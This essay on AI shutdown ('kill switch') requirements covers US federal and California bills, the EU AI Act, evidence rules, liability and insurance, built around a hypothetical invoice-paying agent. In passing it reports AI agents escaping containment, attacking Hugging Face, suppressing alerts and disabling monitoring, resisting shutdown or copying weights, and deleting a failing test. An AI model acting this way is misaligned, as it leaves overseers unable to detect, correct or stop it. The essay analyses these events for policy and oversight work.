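| Incidents without a minimum harm | Interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor or shutdown mechanism, loss of control |
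| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after the company becomes aware of it |
| Civil penalty | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

A company that defied an order for 30 days could therefore owe $600 million. The invoice firm's revenue would be far below the threshold. The developer of its model might meet the threshold, but the firm runs the model from public weights, so the developer could not cut off the firm's access.

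The draft does not expressly require the switch to be tested or certified before an incident. The audit it requires comes after a shutdown order. If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the department can order the company to take proportionate action. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the operating data it sends back), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify the company's compliance through an audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

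That would help establish whether the company stopped the system when the government told it to, but it would be much less useful for establishing whether the company could have stopped it the week before. The duty to preserve evidence doesn't mention the switch's software or settings, which an investigator would most want to see. It also begins only when the government gives the order. A company that discovers an incident on April 21 has until May 6 to report it, and its engineers could repair the switch in that time.

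Another provision weakens the incentive to test. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a company that runs monthly drills and repairs what it finds, but a company that never tests could discover a defect during an incident, repair it the same day, and argue that it had committed no violation. Congress could avoid this by limiting the grace period to defects found in scheduled tests.

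CISA might fill some of these gaps. It could write rules that define maintaining a capability to include testing it and keeping the results, and it would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment. A company might challenge a mandatory test in court by arguing that Congress had required a capability, not proof of one. The department could also subpoena drill records before any incident, if the company had kept any. Customers and journalists could not get those records through open-records requests, because the draft exempts nonpublic information that companies submit.

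Another problem is that the definition of an incident covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption is presumably meant to let companies look for bad behavior in the laboratory without having to report every discovery as an emergency. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the incidents at Anthropic also began in tests. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the attack. The department could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's production systems were not one. The draft doesn't define "structured testing" separately, so it is hard to say who would win. It would be safer to exempt only events that stay inside the test environment.

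IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. None of these federal proposals is law.

### California, from a veto to a verified switch

California nearly required a shutdown switch in August 2024, when its Legislature passed SB 1047. Before training began, developers of the most expensive models would have needed the capability for a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy they controlled, but not copies controlled by others. From 2026, an outside auditor would also have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill didn't specify a shutdown drill, but an auditor could hardly have assessed compliance without examining the switch.

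Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The legislature then passed a compromise, *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and manage safety incidents, and to report critical incidents to the state, but it does not require a shutdown switch. Illinois and New York have similar laws, CalMatters reports, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this might require further legislation.

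SB 53 lets many failures go unreported. According to CalMatters, developers must report mostly when someone has died or been injured, or when a catastrophic risk has materialized. The law measures catastrophe in terms such as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could discover that its shutdown switch had failed for an hour and repair it without reporting the failure.

Governor Newsom of California returned to the idea of a shutdown switch in his order of September 18, 2026. He asked officials whether the state should require one for frontier models, with its efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent verification organization. He also asked about independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file. The order doesn't require any company to build or test anything, but its wording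 is closer than the federal draft's to what an investigator needs, since two visits a year would hardly count as "ongoing" verification.

Officials responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the California governor's office, summarizes the shutdown recommendation as "verified risk-containment protocols". According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down in an emergency. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the proposal, describes a tested shutdown plan that an independent evaluator checks. Companies would also have to look for ways a shutdown might fail, such as a model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider gaining access to the controls.

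These descriptions could fit very different laws. A verifier could check a protocol by reading it or by watching an engineer use it. Knight Capital's certificate covered only processes, which shows the risk of relying on reading alone. If legislators want evidence about the switch, they should require a demonstration on the live system and specify how often it must be repeated. None of these accounts gives a test interval, a time limit for the stop, or a rule for keeping drill results, so the invoice firm still couldn't fill in most of its form.

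Some of the other recommendations would produce better evidence anyway. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would give engineers less time to repair the switch before the state learned of the failure. Wiblin adds that they would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, who might know about a failed drill that was never recorded. Companies would also bear the burden of proving that they comply, and a court could require that proof before letting them develop models further. A company that had thrown away its drill reports would then have trouble proving compliance.

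### California's proposed emergency power

The same report recommends that the state itself be able to order a shutdown. CalMatters describes this as a power for when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed.

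After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance. Its investigators would learn more if the law also required drill reports and a record of later changes.

The federal draft lets the Secretary issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". California's version could apply before anyone suffers harm, which makes it more useful in an emergency and easier to misuse.

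The two California proposals, the tested switch and the state order, may not become law for some time. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed independent verification and shutdown authority, according to Wiblin. Still, a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. Bills passed in a special session need only a simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ends.

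A law passed quickly could also take effect before verifiers are available, since the state's criteria for designating them under SB 813 are not due until May 2027. Legislators could at first require companies to run their own drills and seal the records, then add the outside verifier once the state has designated enough of them.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed ballot measure under which a state commission would review companies' plans for preventing harms, including loss of human control, and issue, change or revoke annual certifications. The commission could also issue emergency orders, conduct audits and certify independent evaluators. Annual certification of a plan would be weak evidence that a company's shutdown switch works unless the commission used its audit power to test the switch.

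### A stop button in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the invoice firm's form than anything in force in the United States. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

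Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Providers must test their systems against these requirements before selling them or putting them into service.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months, which is less time than Anthropic took to find its January incident. Providers must keep a technical file for ten years, and regulators can ask to see it. The file must include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. But the act doesn't require anyone to seal the reports or deposit them with an outsider, so a dishonest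 provider could backdate one.

Article 43 determines who checks compliance before a system goes on the market. For most of the uses on the EU's list, the provider assesses its own system. Certain biometric systems and many regulated products must be assessed by an outside body, whose certificates expire after four or five years. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Opening a new region that the stop button does not reach would arguably count as one, but the provider would usually be the first to decide, and it might not have noticed the gap.

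The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers can already get a fairly clear idea from Article 14 of what they will have to build, but investigators cannot enforce it until those dates.

The EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* points out that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks, protect their models and report serious incidents, but doesn't mention an emergency off switch. The act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and fine one that refuses. The EU can therefore do something close to ordering a shutdown, but it doesn't expressly require these providers to show beforehand that they can carry one out.

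The UK government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Both points are true and are good arguments against relying on a national switch, but they are weak arguments against requiring a British company to show that it can stop its own agent.

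### Whether a government should be able to order a stop

Much of the debate concerns what would justify a shutdown order. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the AI risk trade publication Bureau of AI, notes that legislators can authorize a shutdown in one sentence, but that it is harder to establish what evidence is enough, who may act on it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The federal draft, for example, defines loss of control as a system pursuing, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test because it was told to make the errors disappear.

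Officials may lack the evidence to meet a stricter trigger. If OpenAI's own on-call staff could not recognize the danger in June, a state official in Sacramento would hardly have had compelling evidence of a catastrophe. It seems better to set a low bar for small, reversible steps by the company and a high one for a government order. The federal draft moves toward this approach, since the milder measures it asks the Secretary to consider would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. Legislators could adopt a duty to test the switch without settling which triggers to use, because that duty needs none.

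Officials could also abuse the power. The US government's June directive to Anthropic is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was justified. A governor or president who had quarreled with an AI company could shut down its main product for a week and claim it was a precaution. Under the federal draft, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the department that issued it decides. If the department does not respond within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. California's proposal offers more protection because a court could suspend the order early on. Wiblin expects companies to challenge any such law on due process grounds, and to argue that it violates free speech or reaches beyond California's borders.

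Testing beforehand would also limit abuse. Officials can choose the least restrictive measure only if they know which measures work. A company could use a certificate that listed finer controls, and how long each took in testing, to show a judge that suspending one group of accounts would have been enough. That would be much harder to show if nobody had tried the control.

There is no good answer for models with published weights. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally, according to IT Brew. A law can place the duty on whoever runs a copy, and that operator can certify its own switch. But the federal draft and SB 53 focus on large developers, and people running published models on rented machines will often fall below the thresholds. The draft directs the Secretary to consider how developers release their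 weights when updating its definitions. Lowering the thresholds would cover more operators, but also many small firms that could do little harm and could not easily afford a certifier.

An extortionist could threaten to use a switch that can cut off millions of customers, and a misbehaving agent could try to disable it. Under both the federal draft and California's proposal, officials give the order and the company operates the switch. The weak point is the order, since somebody could impersonate the official who gives it. The company's list of people who can order a stop should include the relevant state or federal office and a phone number for confirming the order. Requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown would make sabotage harder but slow the shutdown, so a drill should measure the delay.

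In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot objects to the whole idea because large organizations run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and stopping all of them because of one agent could do more damage than the agent. The executive thinks no emergency power would have prevented the recent incidents. It would have been more useful, in the executive's view, to know exactly which passwords and network paths each agent could reach, and to be able to revoke access to one system without affecting the rest. That is good advice, and it fits what happened at Anthropic. But revoking one agent's access is itself a shutdown capability, and somebody has to check that it works. The federal draft already includes suspending a single account, so the objection is mostly to a single large switch that the bill does not rely on.

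The table compares the main instruments as of late November 2026.

| Instrument | Must a stop mechanism exist? | Test beforehand, and by whom | Dated record | Who may see it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Yes, at the largest companies | None expressly; CISA might add one by rule | Incident reports; weights and telemetry after an order | Homeland Security; Congress gets a report on each order | Bill |
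| SB 1047 (California) | Yes, for copies the developer controls | Yearly outside audit of compliance, with no explicit drill | Audit report | Attorney general; the public in redacted form | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | No | None for a switch | Safety framework and incident reports | The public sees the framework; the state receives the incident reports | In force |
| Executive Order N-9-26 (California) | No; it asked officials for advice on requiring one | Asked about ongoing outside verification | None | Not applicable | In force, but directs only state agencies |
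| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | Yes | Yes, with a check by an independent verifier | Verifier's findings; details left to legislators | State regulators, unredacted | Recommendation |
| Proposed ballot measure (California) | A protection plan, not expressly a switch | Yearly review of the plan by a state commission | Annual certification | The commission, at least | Proposed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate | Yes, usually by the provider | Signed and dated test reports; automatic logs | Regulators, on request | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
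| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Not expressly | Tests of the model's risks, not of a switch | Technical documentation and incident reports | The EU's AI Office | In force |

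## What the record proves to investigators, courts and insurers

Suppose the invoice firm kept every record described so far, although no law required it to. It has the March 1 certificate, the report of the April 1 drill, and a sealed snapshot from every night since March 1. At 2:00 a.m. on April 20, a copy of its agent in the new region starts reclaiming overpayments that never happened, taking money from suppliers' accounts once a minute. An alert goes off at 2:15. The bank blocks the agent at 3:30, after 90 withdrawals. A supplier sues, and the firm replies that it had a certified kill switch.

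That reply is a defense only if the switch worked when the certifier tested it and still worked on April 20. The switch must also have reached the copy that took the money, and someone with the authority to use it must have been able to do so in time.

| Finding | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The switch worked when tested | Certificate, drill report, both signatures, the bank's record of the test payments | Yes, on two days |
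| It still worked on April 20 | Hardware quotes, nightly snapshots, tests after each release | Probably, in East and West |
| It reached the copy involved | The snapshot from the night before | No |
| Someone could have used it in time | Rota, phone records, alert log, login records | Unclear until the investigator has all of them |

Two clean tests are compatible with a switch that fails up to 78 percent of the time, by the earlier formula. The evidence for April 20 is stronger than that, because the servers' quotes matched those attached to the drill report, so the switch's software had not changed. The quotes don't cover the cloud provider's login service, so the investigator would also need the provider's record of outages that night.

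Because of the new region, the firm can hardly claim that nobody saw the risk. The certificate, which lapsed on April 10, had listed a new region as a change that would void it. It also doesn't help the firm much that nobody predicted this particular misbehavior. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise manner in which it happened, and that published incidents have made unauthorized actions by AI agents foreseeable.

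The record also helps to divide up the loss. If the duty manager had given the order at 2:15 and a connected switch had taken the full five minutes, the agent would still have made about 20 withdrawals, so the gap in the switch explains at most the other 70. If she slept through the alert, the firm's lawyers could argue that the gap made no difference because nobody would have used the switch, though using one failure to excuse another is unlikely to impress a judge.

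Now suppose the copy was running in East, where the switch worked. The firm can show that it could have stopped the agent within five minutes, but the agent ran for 90. Strong evidence that the switch worked makes the firm's failure to use it look worse, and the blame may fall on the duty manager, whose job title is on the certificate. Htin warns in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" for faults in the system's design. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Uber settled with the victim's family. Because attention fades during such monitoring, the firm should record not only whether the duty manager had a button but also what the system showed her and when.

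### An unaltered log can still leave the question open

The agent's log could be identical on two nights, listing 90 withdrawals, the time of each, and the permission the agent used, even if a person could have stopped the agent on only one of those nights. Suppose the duty manager was at her desk with a working login on Monday, but her login expired at midnight on Tuesday, leaving nobody able to stop the agent. The log would not show this difference, however well the firm had sealed it.

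*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion of "evidentiary adequacy" for records used to settle yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human could intervene or whether protected data left a company. A record is adequate only if some procedure, using the record alone, gives the right answer in every case within the question's scope. Janssen argues that the record must therefore sort events into legally relevant categories, so that a reader can tell which data were protected or which person had authority. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, which for human intervention means who held authority when the agent acted and whether they had enough time to use it.

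A record needs both parts. A log that identifies the duty manager as authorized does not show that her authority was valid at 2:15, and a list of valid logins doesn't help if nobody knows which of them could stop the agent. Even a record with both parts may be false or incomplete. Janssen says the criterion provides "legibility, not truthfulness", and claims only that it is necessary.

A skeptic could call this a truism, since nobody can use a record to answer a question about something it leaves out. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain what it requires, and plans to test it on three expert panels. The first would get a plain action log, the second a log that also traces where information came from, and the third a record with both the legal categories and the relations. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be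 wrong or trivial. Janssen has not yet reported results.

The criterion is also stricter than a civil court needs, because a judge can combine the log with the phone company's records and the duty manager's testimony to decide what probably happened. The criterion is more useful to engineers deciding what to record. Companies tend to respond to an incident by logging more of everything, but more withdrawal records would not show whether the duty manager's login worked.

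### Practicing the search for records

A firm may have all the right records and be unable to find them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in March 2026, proposes that companies practice by taking one recent decision that an AI system influenced and assembling a file that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. It suggests 72 hours to assemble the file as a starting point for some kinds of work, depending on the risk. A proof drill does not replace a shutdown drill, because nobody stops the AI system.

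A regulator could ask for the same file during a routine examination or after a complaint. The Regulatory Review would treat a missing or late file as a sign of weak controls that require repairs and another test, not as proof of wrongdoing. The table applies both proposals to a withdrawal at 2:40 a.m. on April 20.

| Proposal | What the record needs | The invoice firm's version |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen | Events sorted into legally relevant categories | Which entries are withdrawals, alerts or shutdown orders, and which staff count as authorized |
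| Janssen | Authority and time to act | Whether the duty manager's login worked at 2:15, and how long a stop would have taken |
| The Regulatory Review | An audit trail | The invoice, the agent's output, the withdrawal and any human changes, each with a time |
| The Regulatory Review | The system in force | The release, its instructions and settings, and who approved the new region |
| The Regulatory Review | The chain of reliance | The payment records from which the agent concluded that the firm had overpaid |
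| The Regulatory Review | Accountability and learning | Who was responsible for review, what checks took place, monitoring from that period, and later changes with their reasons |

The proof drill's file would explain the withdrawal well but might not show whether anyone could have prevented it. To check that, the certifier could pick a payment at random and also ask the firm to show who could have stopped it at that minute. If the new region ran 20 copies alongside the original 340, one random payment would have had about a 6 percent chance of coming from there. A sample of ten would have had a 44 percent chance of including at least one payment from the new region. If it did, the firm would have found the gap there while looking for evidence that the switch worked.

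### What a court accepts

In US federal courts, a sealed record is fairly easy to authenticate. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), in force since December 2017, covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person can certify in writing that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, and normally doesn't have to testify. Rule 902(13) allows written certification of records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result, which would include the nightly snapshots. The firm must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the records.

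Authentication shows only that the record is what the firm claims it is. The supplier can still argue that the drill report is false or irrelevant, or that it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it states is true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for records that a business regularly keeps, if someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event and nothing suggests that the record is untrustworthy.

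A monthly drill report fits that exception better than a report written after the damage. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to let a railroad use its engineer's statement about a crossing accident as a business record. The railroad took such statements routinely, but they were mainly useful in lawsuits rather than in running trains. The firm is more likely to get its drill reports admitted if its engineers use them to repair the switch. The supplier can more easily introduce the firm's report of a failed drill, because Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party use an opponent's own statements against it.

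State courts have their own rules. Vermont courts presume that a record entered a blockchain, a type of shared log, on the date the blockchain shows, but state law expressly excludes the truth of the record's contents from this presumption.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a firm loses electronic records it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. If the firm failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records, and they can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the firm meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to assume the lost records were unfavorable or deciding the whole case against the firm.

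A firm that routinely deletes its March logs on April 15 is probably safe from sanctions under Rule 37(e). So is a firm that never runs a drill, because the rule doesn't require anyone to create evidence. AI-specific law does little to fill this gap. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified what an operator must preserve. A custodian's copy is the better remedy, because the supplier then doesn't have to prove why the firm deleted its own.

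Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that nobody has changed the data since, unless the other side proves otherwise. A qualified timestamp comes from a provider that a national authority has approved and meets certain technical requirements. Courts may not reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it isn't qualified, but the party relying on it may have to prove that it is accurate. A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in a qualified electronic ledger, which could help a firm prove that one shutdown drill came after another. Neither presumption covers whether a drill happened as described.

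The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it riskier to withhold records. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove negligence.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, which could eventually include the AI Act's stop-button requirement. The defendant can rebut these presumptions,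 and a sealed drill report would be obvious evidence to offer.

Htin describes another presumption, for cases in which technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how an AI system caused harm. The injured person must still show that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. The supplier probably can't use the directive anyway, because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A family might have a claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but a company that lost money would not.

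### Should a certificate protect the firm?

The case for legal protection starts from how vague negligence is. Htin uses a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a program that compares the two lists of regions costs $5,000 a year, and an unconnected region has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss (P times L) is $20,000 a year, more than the program's cost, so the firm should buy it. By April 11, the case for acting is even stronger, because the snapshot has recorded a real gap that an engineer could close in an afternoon.

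Firms seldom know the probability of harm (P) in advance, and judges may overestimate it once the harm has happened. Htin therefore wants compliance with any widely recognized standard to count as initial evidence of reasonable care. Firms would then know what they have to do and be rewarded for doing it. Without that reward, a court may treat a firm that paid for certification exactly like a competitor that spent nothing.

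Htin notes that Texas already offers some protection to companies that follow the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or another recognized framework. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so the protection applies to state penalties and does not prevent an injured person from suing on other grounds.

Critics worry that companies will buy certificates mainly to escape lawsuits. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) relays a warning from the Future Society, a nonprofit, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits for that purpose. Few commenters discussed legal protection, and some of them doubted that companies should get it for harm their AI systems cause. NTIA recommended only that the government examine the options thoroughly, with input from affected people as well as companies.

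California's legislature weakened the protection as SB 813 moved through its drafts, and applying each version to April 20 shows why. Under an affirmative defense, the firm could have tried to defeat the claim with its March 1 certificate, leaving the supplier to argue about whether a lapsed certificate counted. The supplier could have rebutted a presumption of reasonable care with the ten snapshots, but only if she knew they existed. As enacted, SB 813 gives a qualifying audit neither effect, and the judge can weigh the audit and the snapshots together.

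The enacted version seems the best of the three for a shutdown certificate, because even an accurate certificate can fail to apply to the system that did the damage. If legislators want to offer more protection, they could limit it to the system, actions and dates on the certificate, and require the firm to prove that nothing had voided the certificate.

### The temptation not to test

A firm's lawyer might reasonably advise against the whole scheme. The snapshots give the supplier ten signed and dated records of a fault that the firm ignored, when she would otherwise have struggled to prove that the region was unconnected on April 20. A failed drill would be even worse for the firm, because the engineers would have seen the failure themselves.

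Existing law gives the firm little protection from its own records. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents the supplier from using the firm's April 21 repair to prove negligence, although she can use it to show that a repair was feasible if the firm disputes that. The rule covers only measures taken after the harm, so if the firm had failed a drill on April 1 and repaired the switch on April 2, before the harm, the supplier could use both records as evidence.

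The lawyer's advice is still bad for most firms. Negligence includes what a firm should have known, so a firm that never tested can't simply plead ignorance, and a failed drill followed by a repair the next day is decent evidence of care. Firms that find faults and don't fix them have the most to fear from a record, so voluntary schemes will tend to miss the firms that most need testing.

Privilege can keep some material out of court, and some companies try to get it by having a law firm commission the test, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. The same reasoning would apply to a monthly drill. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court also refused to protect a shipping company's routine pre-accident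 safety reviews, reasoning that companies have plenty of reasons to conduct such reviews without that protection.

A legislature can create a stronger privilege. The US Congress did this for surveys of dangerous roads because state and local officials feared that listing hazards would help people sue them. Such a privilege can also keep evidence from people harmed on those roads, as *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) illustrates. Ignacio Guillen's wife had died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State for which the county had already sought federal safety funding. The US Supreme Court upheld the privilege, which covered material officials had gathered for the funding program but not records the police had made for their own purposes.

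A narrower option is to let firms file some material confidentially. Since 2005, US hospitals have been able to send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organizations, and those analyses are generally privileged. The patient's medical record is not, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. An AI firm could likewise file its engineers' discussion of a failed shutdown drill confidentially with its certifier, while courts could still obtain the time of the order, the number of copies still running and the date of the repair. The certifier could then warn other clients about a common fault without naming the firm.

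If the rules require every firm to run a monthly drill, a firm can't improve its legal position by staying ignorant, and a missing report is itself a violation. Firms could still run easy drills, so the rules would have to specify the difficulty. The Texas law adds a useful incentive to test by giving a company a defense against state enforcement if it discovers a violation through its own testing. It seems best to require the tests, keep the results available to courts, and protect only the engineers' frank discussion of what went wrong. Protecting the results too would encourage more testing, but it would harm the people testing is meant to protect.

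### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mostly concerns containment and monitoring, but the case will depend heavily on evidence about safeguards before the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it removed protections from experimental models, violated its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

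NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent can suppress alerts, an operator with a working shutdown switch may never learn that it should use it.

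California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. If OpenAI had deposited dated safeguard tests with a custodian, the state could have subpoenaed the custodian as well. The deposit might also have helped OpenAI, since a June test showing that the isolation worked would answer the charge of misleading the public better than an explanation written in November.

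The parties may disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's August report says the company detected suspicious activity itself on July 19 and traced it the next day. An alert log that an outsider had dated in July would help settle this.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties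 would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state's requests for court-ordered changes and for the profits from the alleged misconduct matter much more.

### What an insurer would do with the certificate

An insurer can reward testing before anything goes wrong. Htin describes premiums as a version of the Hand formula, in which a firm will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than it saves in premiums. If a year of drills costs the invoice firm $30,000 and reduces its premium by $40,000, the firm has a reason to run them even if it ignores the lawsuit they might prevent. Insurers also see claims from many firms, so they may notice that unconnected regions are a common cause of loss before any one firm does.

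The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, already combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. A shutdown drill would fit naturally into such an audit.

A cyber insurance case shows the risk of relying on a firm's word. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall, and sued to cancel the policy. The company agreed to cancel, which left it without cover for the attack under that policy. Its mistake resembles the invoice firm's, since the safeguard existed but protected less than the insurer thought.

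An insurer that asks for a shutdown certificate must decide what happens when the certificate lapses. If the policy pays only while the certificate is valid, the invoice firm lost its cover on April 10, and the supplier may be suing a firm that can't pay her. The insurer could instead keep the firm covered but make it bear a larger share of any loss until the certifier has seen a new test. It could also receive the nightly snapshots itself and call the firm on April 11.
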